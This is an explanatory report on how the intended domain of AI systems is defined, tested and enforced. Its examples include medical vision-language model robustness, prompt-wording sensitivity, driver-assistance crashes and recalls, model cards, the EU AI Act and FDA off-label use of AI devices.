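A general model can also lose its lead when image quality is poor. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on medical images before and after adding faults such as blur, noise and the streaks that metal causes in CT scans. None of the five had received extra training for the question-answering test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on damaged ones. GPT-4o mini, a general model from 2024, scored 50.0% on clean images and lost about 6 points, while the medical model MedGemma lost 3.1 points.

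Someone who chose the most accurate model on clean images would therefore have picked Gemini, which deteriorated most. If its loss is a plain average, Gemini's accuracy fell to about 31%, compared with 25% for guessing on questions with four options.

The size of the drop needs some caution. Cui and colleagues also report that the most harmful single faults, two kinds of blur, lowered scores by around 8 points. If that were an average over all five models, the losses of Gemini, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma alone would bring it to about 9 points, so the figures probably rest on different calculations. Accuracy also counts a refusal as an error, so the score doesn't show whether Gemini misread the damaged images or declined to answer, which would be much safer for a hospital.

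General models did worst at marking where something was in the image. Without extra training, they succeeded in at most 10% of cases. A version of MedGemma with extra training succeeded in 69.2% of cases, but this fell to 29.0% on damaged images.

### Narrow training on top of a broad model

Developers often add a small trained part to a broad model, and the result can be as narrow as any other classifier. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left three broad models unchanged, trained a probe on one collection of questions and images, and tested it on others. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on pathology. Most of the questions have two possible answers, so guessing gives roughly 50%.

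| Broad model | Pathology (PathVQA) | Radiology (SLAKE) | Radiology (VQA-RAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 82.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-V0-7B | 84.6% | 53.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83.8% | 56.6% | 52.9% |

Probes trained on SLAKE scored between 68% and 84% on it, so the broad models' features contained useful information about radiology that the pathology probes had not learned to use. Some transfer occurred within radiology. Probes trained on VQA-RAD scored 75.2% and 71.3% on SLAKE with two of the models, but only 54.7% with LLaVA.

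A difference in the questions may explain part of the failure. PathVQA contains only yes-or-no questions, while the radiology collections include a few of other kinds, and the probes can learn which position tends to hold the right answer. The models were also small and much weaker than the commercial ones of late 2026.

The same experiments show that a broad model may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Gemma-4B answered 57.0% of the pathology questions correctly when asked directly, while a probe on its features reached 86.4%, though the probe had the advantage of up to 1,000 labelled examples. When the researchers trained two models on labelled pathology questions, their direct answers became as accurate as the probe's, so at least some of the problem was in how the models used the information they had.

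Pretraining on the right kind of image is not enough if the network learned a different task from the one it will be used for. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines two models whose pretraining used thousands of prostate MRI scans. One, ProFound, learned to fill in hidden parts of a scan. After further training, it outperformed specialised models by 20.7% at correcting distorted scans and by 15.9% at sharpening coarse ones, both of which resemble its pretraining task. At grading how suspicious a scan looked for cancer, it scored 0.634, compared with 0.620 for the same network without any pretraining.

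Huang and colleagues measured how far each model's features moved during the further training. The features moved least, and the gains were largest, when the new task resembled the old one. In the second model, whose pretraining had used marked lesions, the features moved least for outlining lesions and most for correcting distortion, the opposite of the first model. There were only five tasks, so the correlation is only suggestive. The measure also requires training the model on the new task first, which limits its use as a warning.

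### Wording as part of the input

The colon classifier receives only an image, so the same image always produces the same answer. A general model also receives a question, so it can encounter unfamiliar wording as well as unfamiliar images.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking each ten-option question ten times, moving the options round by one place each time. The commercial models' scores of 57.3% to 78.3% were averages over the ten orders. The order of the options should not affect a pathologist's diagnosis, but when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all ten orders, the scores fell to between 31.9% and 61.7%.

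The wording of the question can also matter. The nine models that Gurram and colleagues tested still reported 26.9% of erased polyps when the question named a polyp and 52.4% when it asked about any abnormality. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures come from different images and a second abnormality could make "yes" the right answer to the broader question.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, turned this concern into a definition. They divide the description of a decision into x, the features that affect how good each choice is, and z, everything else about the presentation. In a game about dividing money, x includes the amount and the rules, while z includes whether the text calls someone "Player A" or "Employee 47". Let π(x, z) be the probabilities with which the model chooses each action. Its behaviour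 is portable if there is some function r such that

π(x, z) = r(x)

for every presentation z. The model may respond to the stakes, but a change of presentation alone must leave its probabilities unchanged. The definition also works for a summary of the behaviour, such as the average amount given away.

If each x has exactly one best set of probabilities by the user's standards, a model that always behaves in the best way must be portable, because it must use that set under every presentation of x. If a model behaves differently under two presentations of the same x, it falls short of the best under at least one of them. Portability doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, because a model could make the same bad choice every time.

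#### The experiment

Dong and colleagues took seven economic games and wrote 40 descriptions of each, keeping the rules and payoffs the same but changing the story. They fitted a regression to a model's choices under some of the descriptions and used it to predict the model's choices under one they had left out. They then fitted a second regression to the choices under the left-out description. If the behaviour is portable, the two regressions should make nearly the same predictions.

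Suppose a model gives away half the money when the text calls the recipient a player and a fifth when the text calls them a colleague. For a stake of $100, the first regression predicts $50 and the second predicts $20.

The researchers measured the gap by the total variation distance between the two sets of predictions, each paired with the model's actual choices. If the distance is 0.3, the average of any score between 0 and 1 based on these predictions and choices can differ by at most 0.3 between the two sets. This is an upper limit, so the typical damage may be much smaller.

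| Game | What the model decides | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.052 |
| Beauty contest | A guess that depends on what others will guess | about 0.20 |
| Two-by-two games | One of two moves, given a table of payoffs | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to put into a shared pot | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | How to split money when the other side can refuse | 0.480 |
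| Dictator | How much to give away | 0.525 |
| Trust | How much to hand to a partner who may return some | 0.525 |

The average distance over all seven games was 0.349. Behavior carried over well when the problem was mostly arithmetic but badly when it involved fairness or cooperation. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but increased it by 0.093 in the ultimatum game.

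Some of these changes of story should arguably matter, since a person might reasonably be more generous to a colleague than to an anonymous player. Under the definition, the user decides what belongs in x. If a user cares about the relationship and includes it, some of the measured failures would be appropriate responses.

The four main models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 nano, all from 2024 or 2025 and since replaced by stronger ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had low distances of 0.049 in the lottery, 0.129 in the beauty contest and 0.049 in the two-by-two games. It played only those three games, which were the easiest for the other models, so it is unclear whether better reasoning would also help in the games about fairness and trust.

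### Testing a model with no stated domain

Someone testing the colon classifier knows to collect slides of colon tissue from new patients and hospitals. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't specify such a domain. The model's training data are so broad that it is hard to define what counts as unlike them, and outsiders can rarely inspect them. A filter therefore has no agreed boundary to enforce, and any set of test questions covers only the uses the tester thought of.

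This would matter less if a model's behaviour were portable. Dong and colleagues prove that a description of the model's behaviour learned under some presentations would then be equally accurate under others with the same mix of x. Their experiments show that testers can't assume that behaviour is portable.

A hospital can still limit a general model to one task, fix the wording of the question and the order of the options, and test the model on the hospital's own labelled cases, including poor images and images that should lead to a referral. The model then has a defined domain, much like a narrow classifier's, with test results that apply within it. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

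## How the domain of use is defined and enforced

A hospital can limit a general model or a colon classifier to one task, but nothing in the model enforces that limit. People have to specify its purpose outside the model, in a document, in the surrounding software, or in law.

Safety engineers working on machines such as aircraft and cars have the most developed procedure for defining and enforcing a domain of use. Drivers can exceed the limits of a driver-assistance system when the manufacturer writes those limits down but leaves drivers to observe them.

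### From a written domain to tests

Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, lists the traditional steps for making a system safe. Engineers first define the system's purpose and its operational design domain, the conditions under which it should work. They divide the domain into scenarios, list the hazards in each, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm. Then they choose safeguards, including a safe state for when the system cannot continue, and test the finished system against these requirements. They monitor it for as long as it is in use.

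Dietterich's example is a truck driving itself on a freeway. In one scenario, a car cuts in front from the left, and the truck could hit it, get hit from behind or leave the road. One safeguard is a minimum following distance. That distance depends on how well the brakes work and how accurately the cameras judge the gap, so the brakes and cameras each get their own requirement and test.

Developers of machine learning systems usually gather as much data as they can, often from collections made for other purposes, and train on all of it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main US scientific advisory body, describes how to start from the scenarios instead. For each scenario, the developers decide how many training examples they need and how varied these must be. They can make errors in dangerous scenarios count for more during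 training. A separate team collects the test data, so that one group's oversight is less likely to affect both the training and test data.

Training data chosen in this way no longer reflect how often each situation occurs on the road, so the average error on them doesn't show how often the truck will do harm. The engineers have to estimate that separately.

Simply driving and waiting would take too long. Dietterich's example puts the acceptable risk at one death in 100 million hours. If deaths happen at random at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

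e^(−T/100,000,000)

A fleet of 1,000 trucks would have to drive day and night for about 34 years, or 300 million hours in total, without a death to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than the limit.

Engineers can simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and correct for this by weighting each simulated harm in situation s by P(s)/Q(s), where P(s) is the probability of that situation in real use and Q(s) is its probability in the simulation. Suppose a kind of near miss occurs on one drive in 10,000, but the simulation includes it in half of its runs. Each harm in that situation then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 1,000 simulated drives end in harm, all of them in this situation, the estimated risk is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000 drives.

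In a runway-detection example from Dietterich's lecture, 57.2% of the cases chosen by a method of this kind exposed failures, compared with 0.6% of random cases. But the correction depends on P(s), so the estimate applies only to the domain the engineers described. If the truck moves to roads where that near miss is ten times as common, the risk from it will be ten times as high.

### Why a domain of images is harder to write down

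A speedometer can check a limit such as "no faster than 80 miles an hour", but no simple measurement distinguishes photographs of colon slides from other photographs of the same size.

The National Academies point out that nobody knows how to write a formal specification even for whether an image contains a car. Developers therefore describe the domain in words, such as "stained slides of colon tissue from adults", and rely on examples to connect the words to pixels. The training examples are in effect the specification, which will always have gaps because nobody can collect every possible input.

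Some of the conditions concern facts that the image doesn't show. A slide usually arrives with a record that gives the organ, the patient's age and perhaps the scanner, and ordinary software can refuse a slide whose record doesn't meet the conditions. This check takes little effort and is probably underused. It relies on the record being correct, so it would miss a chest X-ray filed as colon tissue.

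For conditions that are visible in the image, the National Academies suggest listing the ways in which inputs can vary and collecting or simulating examples of each. For a car's cameras, the list might include the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. The number of combinations grows quickly as the list gets longer. Ten kinds of variation with three settings each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and 100 images of each would come to almost six million. The list can also miss conditions that nobody thought of. For example, a list for tissue slides might cover stain, scanner and age but leave out pen marks on the glass.

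A test set can also share a flaw with the training set. A National Academies report mentions a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. If the bears in the test photographs also stood in snow, the system would pass. The report recommends changing the backgrounds to expose such shortcuts.

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, want to extend the operational design domain from cars to other uses of AI, because a structured description of the domain lets testers search systematically for weak points. They consider such a description practically impossible for a foundation model, a broadly trained model on which others build. Developers instead compare foundation models on benchmarks, and can describe a domain only for a particular application built on one.

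### Checking inputs and falling back

A written domain of use limits a system only if something checks whether the system is operating within it. The National Academies give the example of a driving system designed for freeways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can identify the road, while cameras measure the light and check for fog. The fog check is itself a trained model, so it will also make mistakes.

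To train a check of this kind, developers collect examples of every way they can imagine the system leaving its domain. They set a threshold that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms. This can be difficult when departures are rare. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 images, ten of them from another domain, and its detector flags 95% of the foreign images and 1% of the genuine ones. It will flag nine or ten foreign images and about 100 genuine ones. More than nine in ten alarms will be false, and staff may start to dismiss them.

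New things also turn up inside the domain, such as a new type of vehicle on a freeway or a new disease in a hospital. The National Academies recommend a second detector for these, but this detector is hard to test because developers usually want to train on any new example they have, and then the example is no longer new to the system. They can keep some examples back for testing, but they have to assume that future surprises will resemble those examples, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

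Such detectors can fail on the road. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a file from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, concerns a driver-assistance system in about 2.4 million Teslas. The alleged defect was that, in poor visibility, the software did not detect that its performance had degraded or warn the driver.

What the system should do outside its domain depends on the setting. A colon classifier can give no answer and leave the slide to a pathologist, but a truck at full speed can't just switch itself off. If its cameras cannot identify something 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, since either may give it a better view. In a car with driver assistance, the driver has to take over, and so must be paying attention when the system reaches its limits.

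### Driver assistance outside its intended roads

In 2016 a Tesla driver died in a crash in Florida while using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to supervise it. According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017), the road was a divided highway with occasional intersections, and Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads. The software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour. The broadcaster KQED reported that the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes that the system was in use.

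The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order carmakers to change anything, found that the system had worked as designed. It recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to stop such systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* also lists a recommendation that federal agencies verify that carmakers have done so. The board's chairman said satellite maps should make this possible.

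According to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, Tesla changed the car's warnings so that they came sooner when the driver's hands were off the wheel, with the timing depending on the type of road.

The regulator, NHTSA, later examined Autopilot and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Misuse here includes inattention, so some of these crashes may have happened on roads Autopilot was designed for.

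In December 2023 Tesla began a recall of about two million cars under the heading "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". The remedy was a software update which, according to the Tesla enthusiast site Teslarati, applied extra measures when drivers used automated steering away from controlled-access highways and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. The update made automated steering less convenient to use outside the intended roads but did not prevent it.

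NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 98.6% of the cars had received the remedy by July 2025, but that figure does not measure whether drivers stopped misusing the system. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records that the agency opened an inquiry into that question in April 2024, covering use in environments Autopilot was not designed for.

#### A domain enforced by a map

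Ford went further with BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system, whose hands-free mode works only on highways that Ford has approved and mapped. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praises this restriction because it does not depend on drivers obeying a manual. But the report is about two crashes that killed three people in early 2024, when Fords using that mode on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia struck stationary vehicles at night.

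The cars were inside the area the map allowed, so the map could not have prevented either crash. The NTSB judged that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. The permitted domain therefore included conditions in which this safety backup probably did not work.

In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford was traveling at about 72 miles an hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. BlueCruise did not restrict hands-free driving in work zones or require drivers to turn on the car's speed assistance, which follows the posted limit. Drivers could set that feature to allow up to 20 miles an hour over the limit, so even with it on, the car could have been traveling at 65.

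The human fallback also failed. In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in three glances. The camera that monitors attention restarted its countdown at each glance, so the system classified him as attentive. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and probably using her phone. When investigators had someone look at a phone held on top of the steering wheel in a similar car, the system recorded the person as looking at the windshield.

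The NTSB asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, limit speeding and improve the attention monitor. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on such systems, including maximum speeds, because no comprehensive ones existed. Shepardson reported that Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations and that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

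The same report shows why guidelines might be needed. Ford's other mode, in which drivers keep their hands on the wheel, works at up to 113 miles an hour on most roads with suitable lane markings. Six carmakers received the 2017 recommendation, but Ford did not because it didn't yet sell such a system. It later adopted the main safeguard in one mode but left the other much less restricted.

### What model cards add

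An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system should work. A person can stay within those conditions and still misuse the output. For example, a judge could use a reoffending score to decide how much punishment someone deserves. A model card can address this by giving the model's intended uses and users and the uses that are out of scope. Margaret Mitchell and others proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that accompany a model and also describe the data behind it and its test results for different groups.

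"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card rules out using the program to detect emotion, because people labelled the training photographs by how the faces looked, and someone can smile without being happy. An input filter could not enforce this limit.

A model card for the colon classifier could list its nine tissues and state that blood is not among them and that the published accuracy applies only to naming tissues. This would help a hospital engineer choose between models. But the card is a separate file, so a programmer can download and run the weights without opening it. Users also don't have to follow the card unless a contract or a law requires them to.

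### Intended purpose in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to an AI system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider (usually the developer) intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents all count as evidence of this purpose. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, so a provider can't always answer a complaint by pointing to a warning in the manual.

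The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must consider foreseeable misuse when assessing risks and describe the intended purpose in the instructions, which organisations using the systems must follow. Mock and colleagues noted that, under the draft, the risk level depends on an application's purpose, not its technology. The same network can therefore be high-risk in one application and almost unregulated in another.

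The Act also covers those who change a system's purpose. If a hospital set up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, it would take over the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The chatbot's developer would normally have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly excluded conversion into a high-risk system. This exception gives developers a reason to state their exclusions. The transfer of duties makes the party that knows about the new use responsible for it, though a small hospital may be poorly equipped to meet those duties.

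Not all of this is in force in December 2026. The original timetable applied the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to listed uses such as triage, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties do not yet apply to those medical devices on either timetable, and whether they apply to triage depends on whether the postponement was adopted.

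Two other rules already apply. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to tell developers who build on their models what tasks the models are meant for and what uses they allow, with some exceptions for open models. Under the EU's medical device law, a company that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market generally takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

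#### The UK's AI Airlock exercise

Definitions like these are harder to apply to a system that can discuss almost anything. The MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, examined the problem in February 2026 at a workshop in its AI Airlock, a programme for trying out regulation on real products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the views of the participants, who came from industry, medicine, regulation and elsewhere, and is not a statement of MHRA policy.

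The workshop considered two products built on large language models. TORTUS listens to consultations and writes clinical notes, and its maker had registered it in the lowest risk class for medical devices. Numan offered its health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool, outside device regulation, and planned to have it explain customers' own blood test results. The participants thought Nu could become a medical device if it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. For TORTUS, the question was when writing notes becomes helping with a diagnosis.

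Small differences in wording and context affected what participants considered medical. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day usually counts as lifestyle advice, but participants thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They were more inclined to treat "You have this disease" as a medical function than "You may have this disease". That distinction looks easy to exploit, because a maker could add "may" to every answer without changing what patients do next. Participants felt that whether a product counts as medical should depend on what it actually does and the risk it poses, whatever its maker says about it.

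They also thought disclaimers were too weak to prevent off-label use, the use of an authorised product outside its stated purpose. They preferred technical limits, such as restricting the system to a fixed list of uses or switching off diagnostic answers in a tool that isn't meant for clinicians. The NTSB had asked carmakers for similar limits.

If a regulated tool refuses a patient's question, the patient can ask a general chatbot, which may answer even though no maker is responsible for that medical use. The workshop participants wanted unregulated models to stop giving medical advice, but the workshop had no power to enforce this. They also suggested a system for reporting devices used outside their intended purpose. Patients may not know what a product has been validated for, so clinicians and the health service would have to notice most of the problems.

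Human oversight can weaken over time, too. TORTUS expects doctors to check its notes, but the more accurate the notes are, the less carefully doctors may read them.

### Labels and off-label use in the United States

American law restricts what makers may claim for a device much more tightly than how doctors may use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for the uses in its label. Doctors may then generally use it for other patients or conditions if they judge this appropriate, but the maker generally may not promote those uses.

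Device labels are often vague. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the 952 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024.

| Patient ages in the label | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of age | 565 | 59.3% |
| Adults, 18 and over | 272 | 28.6% |
| All ages, or adults and children in general terms | 102 | 10.7% |
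| Specific ages under 18 | 42 | 4.4% |

Thirty-five devices appear in both the second and the last row. Only five products were exclusively for children, the first of them from 2020.

Devices outside the 4.4% do not necessarily exclude children. About a quarter were for adults only, but most labels did not mention age, so a doctor who wants to use one of those devices on a child can't tell from the label whether the use is off-label. The labels that mention all ages are not much more informative, because none of the 102 devices had a registered clinical trial listed that would show whether the makers had tested them on children.

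US labelling regulations for drugs cover use in children, but those for devices have no instructions about age. The FDA's device centre counts everyone under 22 as a paediatric patient. Of 116 devices labelled for some patients under 22, 74 were for people aged 18 and over.

#### Recalls as a measure of misuse

The harm from using a device outside its label is difficult to measure, and recalls are one of the few public signs of it. Of 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between August 1995 and August 2024, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled by the end of that period, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Among devices not yet recalled, those with reports of incorrect use were recalled at an estimated 3.33 times the rate of the others.

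The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.97 to 10.71, a range that includes both no difference (a ratio of 1) and a tenfold increase. Incorrect use is also a broad category that can include handling errors by people using a device for its proper purpose. The result is a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish that off-label use leads to recalls.

Recall counts also differ. Zapotoczny and colleagues report 136 recalls for their 952 devices, or 14.3%, although their breakdown by age label accounts for no more than 80. Neither study's count would include wrong answers that nobody noticed, and a classifier used in the wrong domain tends to fail in this way.

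#### The argument over off-label use

*Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, an American law review note from 2024, proposes replacing the FDA's non-binding guidance with binding federal rules, backed by state regulators. Off-label use of drugs is common and often helps patients, but the note points out that doctors are not specialists in AI and may be unable to make an informed decision about using a model outside its label.

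Many programs trained on adults perform poorly on young children, which supports this concern. A paediatric radiologist might recognise a false alarm about a baby's normal anatomy, but a doctor with less experience of babies' X-rays might not, and that doctor would have more use for the program.

A strict ban on using models in untested age groups may leave some children with no tool at all, because no device is authorised for their condition. Zapotoczny and colleagues examined 18 clinical areas and found that ten, including pathology and ophthalmology, had no AI device labelled specifically for patients under 18. A ban would also block some good models, since the coeliac disease model shows that an adult model can sometimes work almost as well in children.

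Patients with rare diseases are in a similar position, and more testing can help them only to a limited extent. If a hospital has 20 patients with a rare disease and a model identifies 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. A regulator that insisted on a narrower interval might wait years for enough patients, and a company would have little reason to pay for the study.

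Demanding more evidence for children could therefore reduce the number of devices labelled for them and push doctors towards off-label use. Zapotoczny and colleagues see signs that reviewers already expect more. Of the devices labelled for specific ages under 18, 14.3% listed a registered trial, compared with 6.6% of those labelled for adults. The FDA also took longer to review the devices for under-18s. They acknowledge that companies report trials inconsistently.

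The proposals are stricter than the current rules but stop short of a ban. The FDA would require makers to state ages in a standard format, and a maker that claims its product is for "all ages" would have to report results for children or justify leaving them out. Where data on children are scarce, a maker could agree on a plan with the FDA in advance, update the model and collect more evidence after release, and extend the label as results came in. Makers can already apply to extend a label to children, but only seven of the 372 companies in the study had done so.
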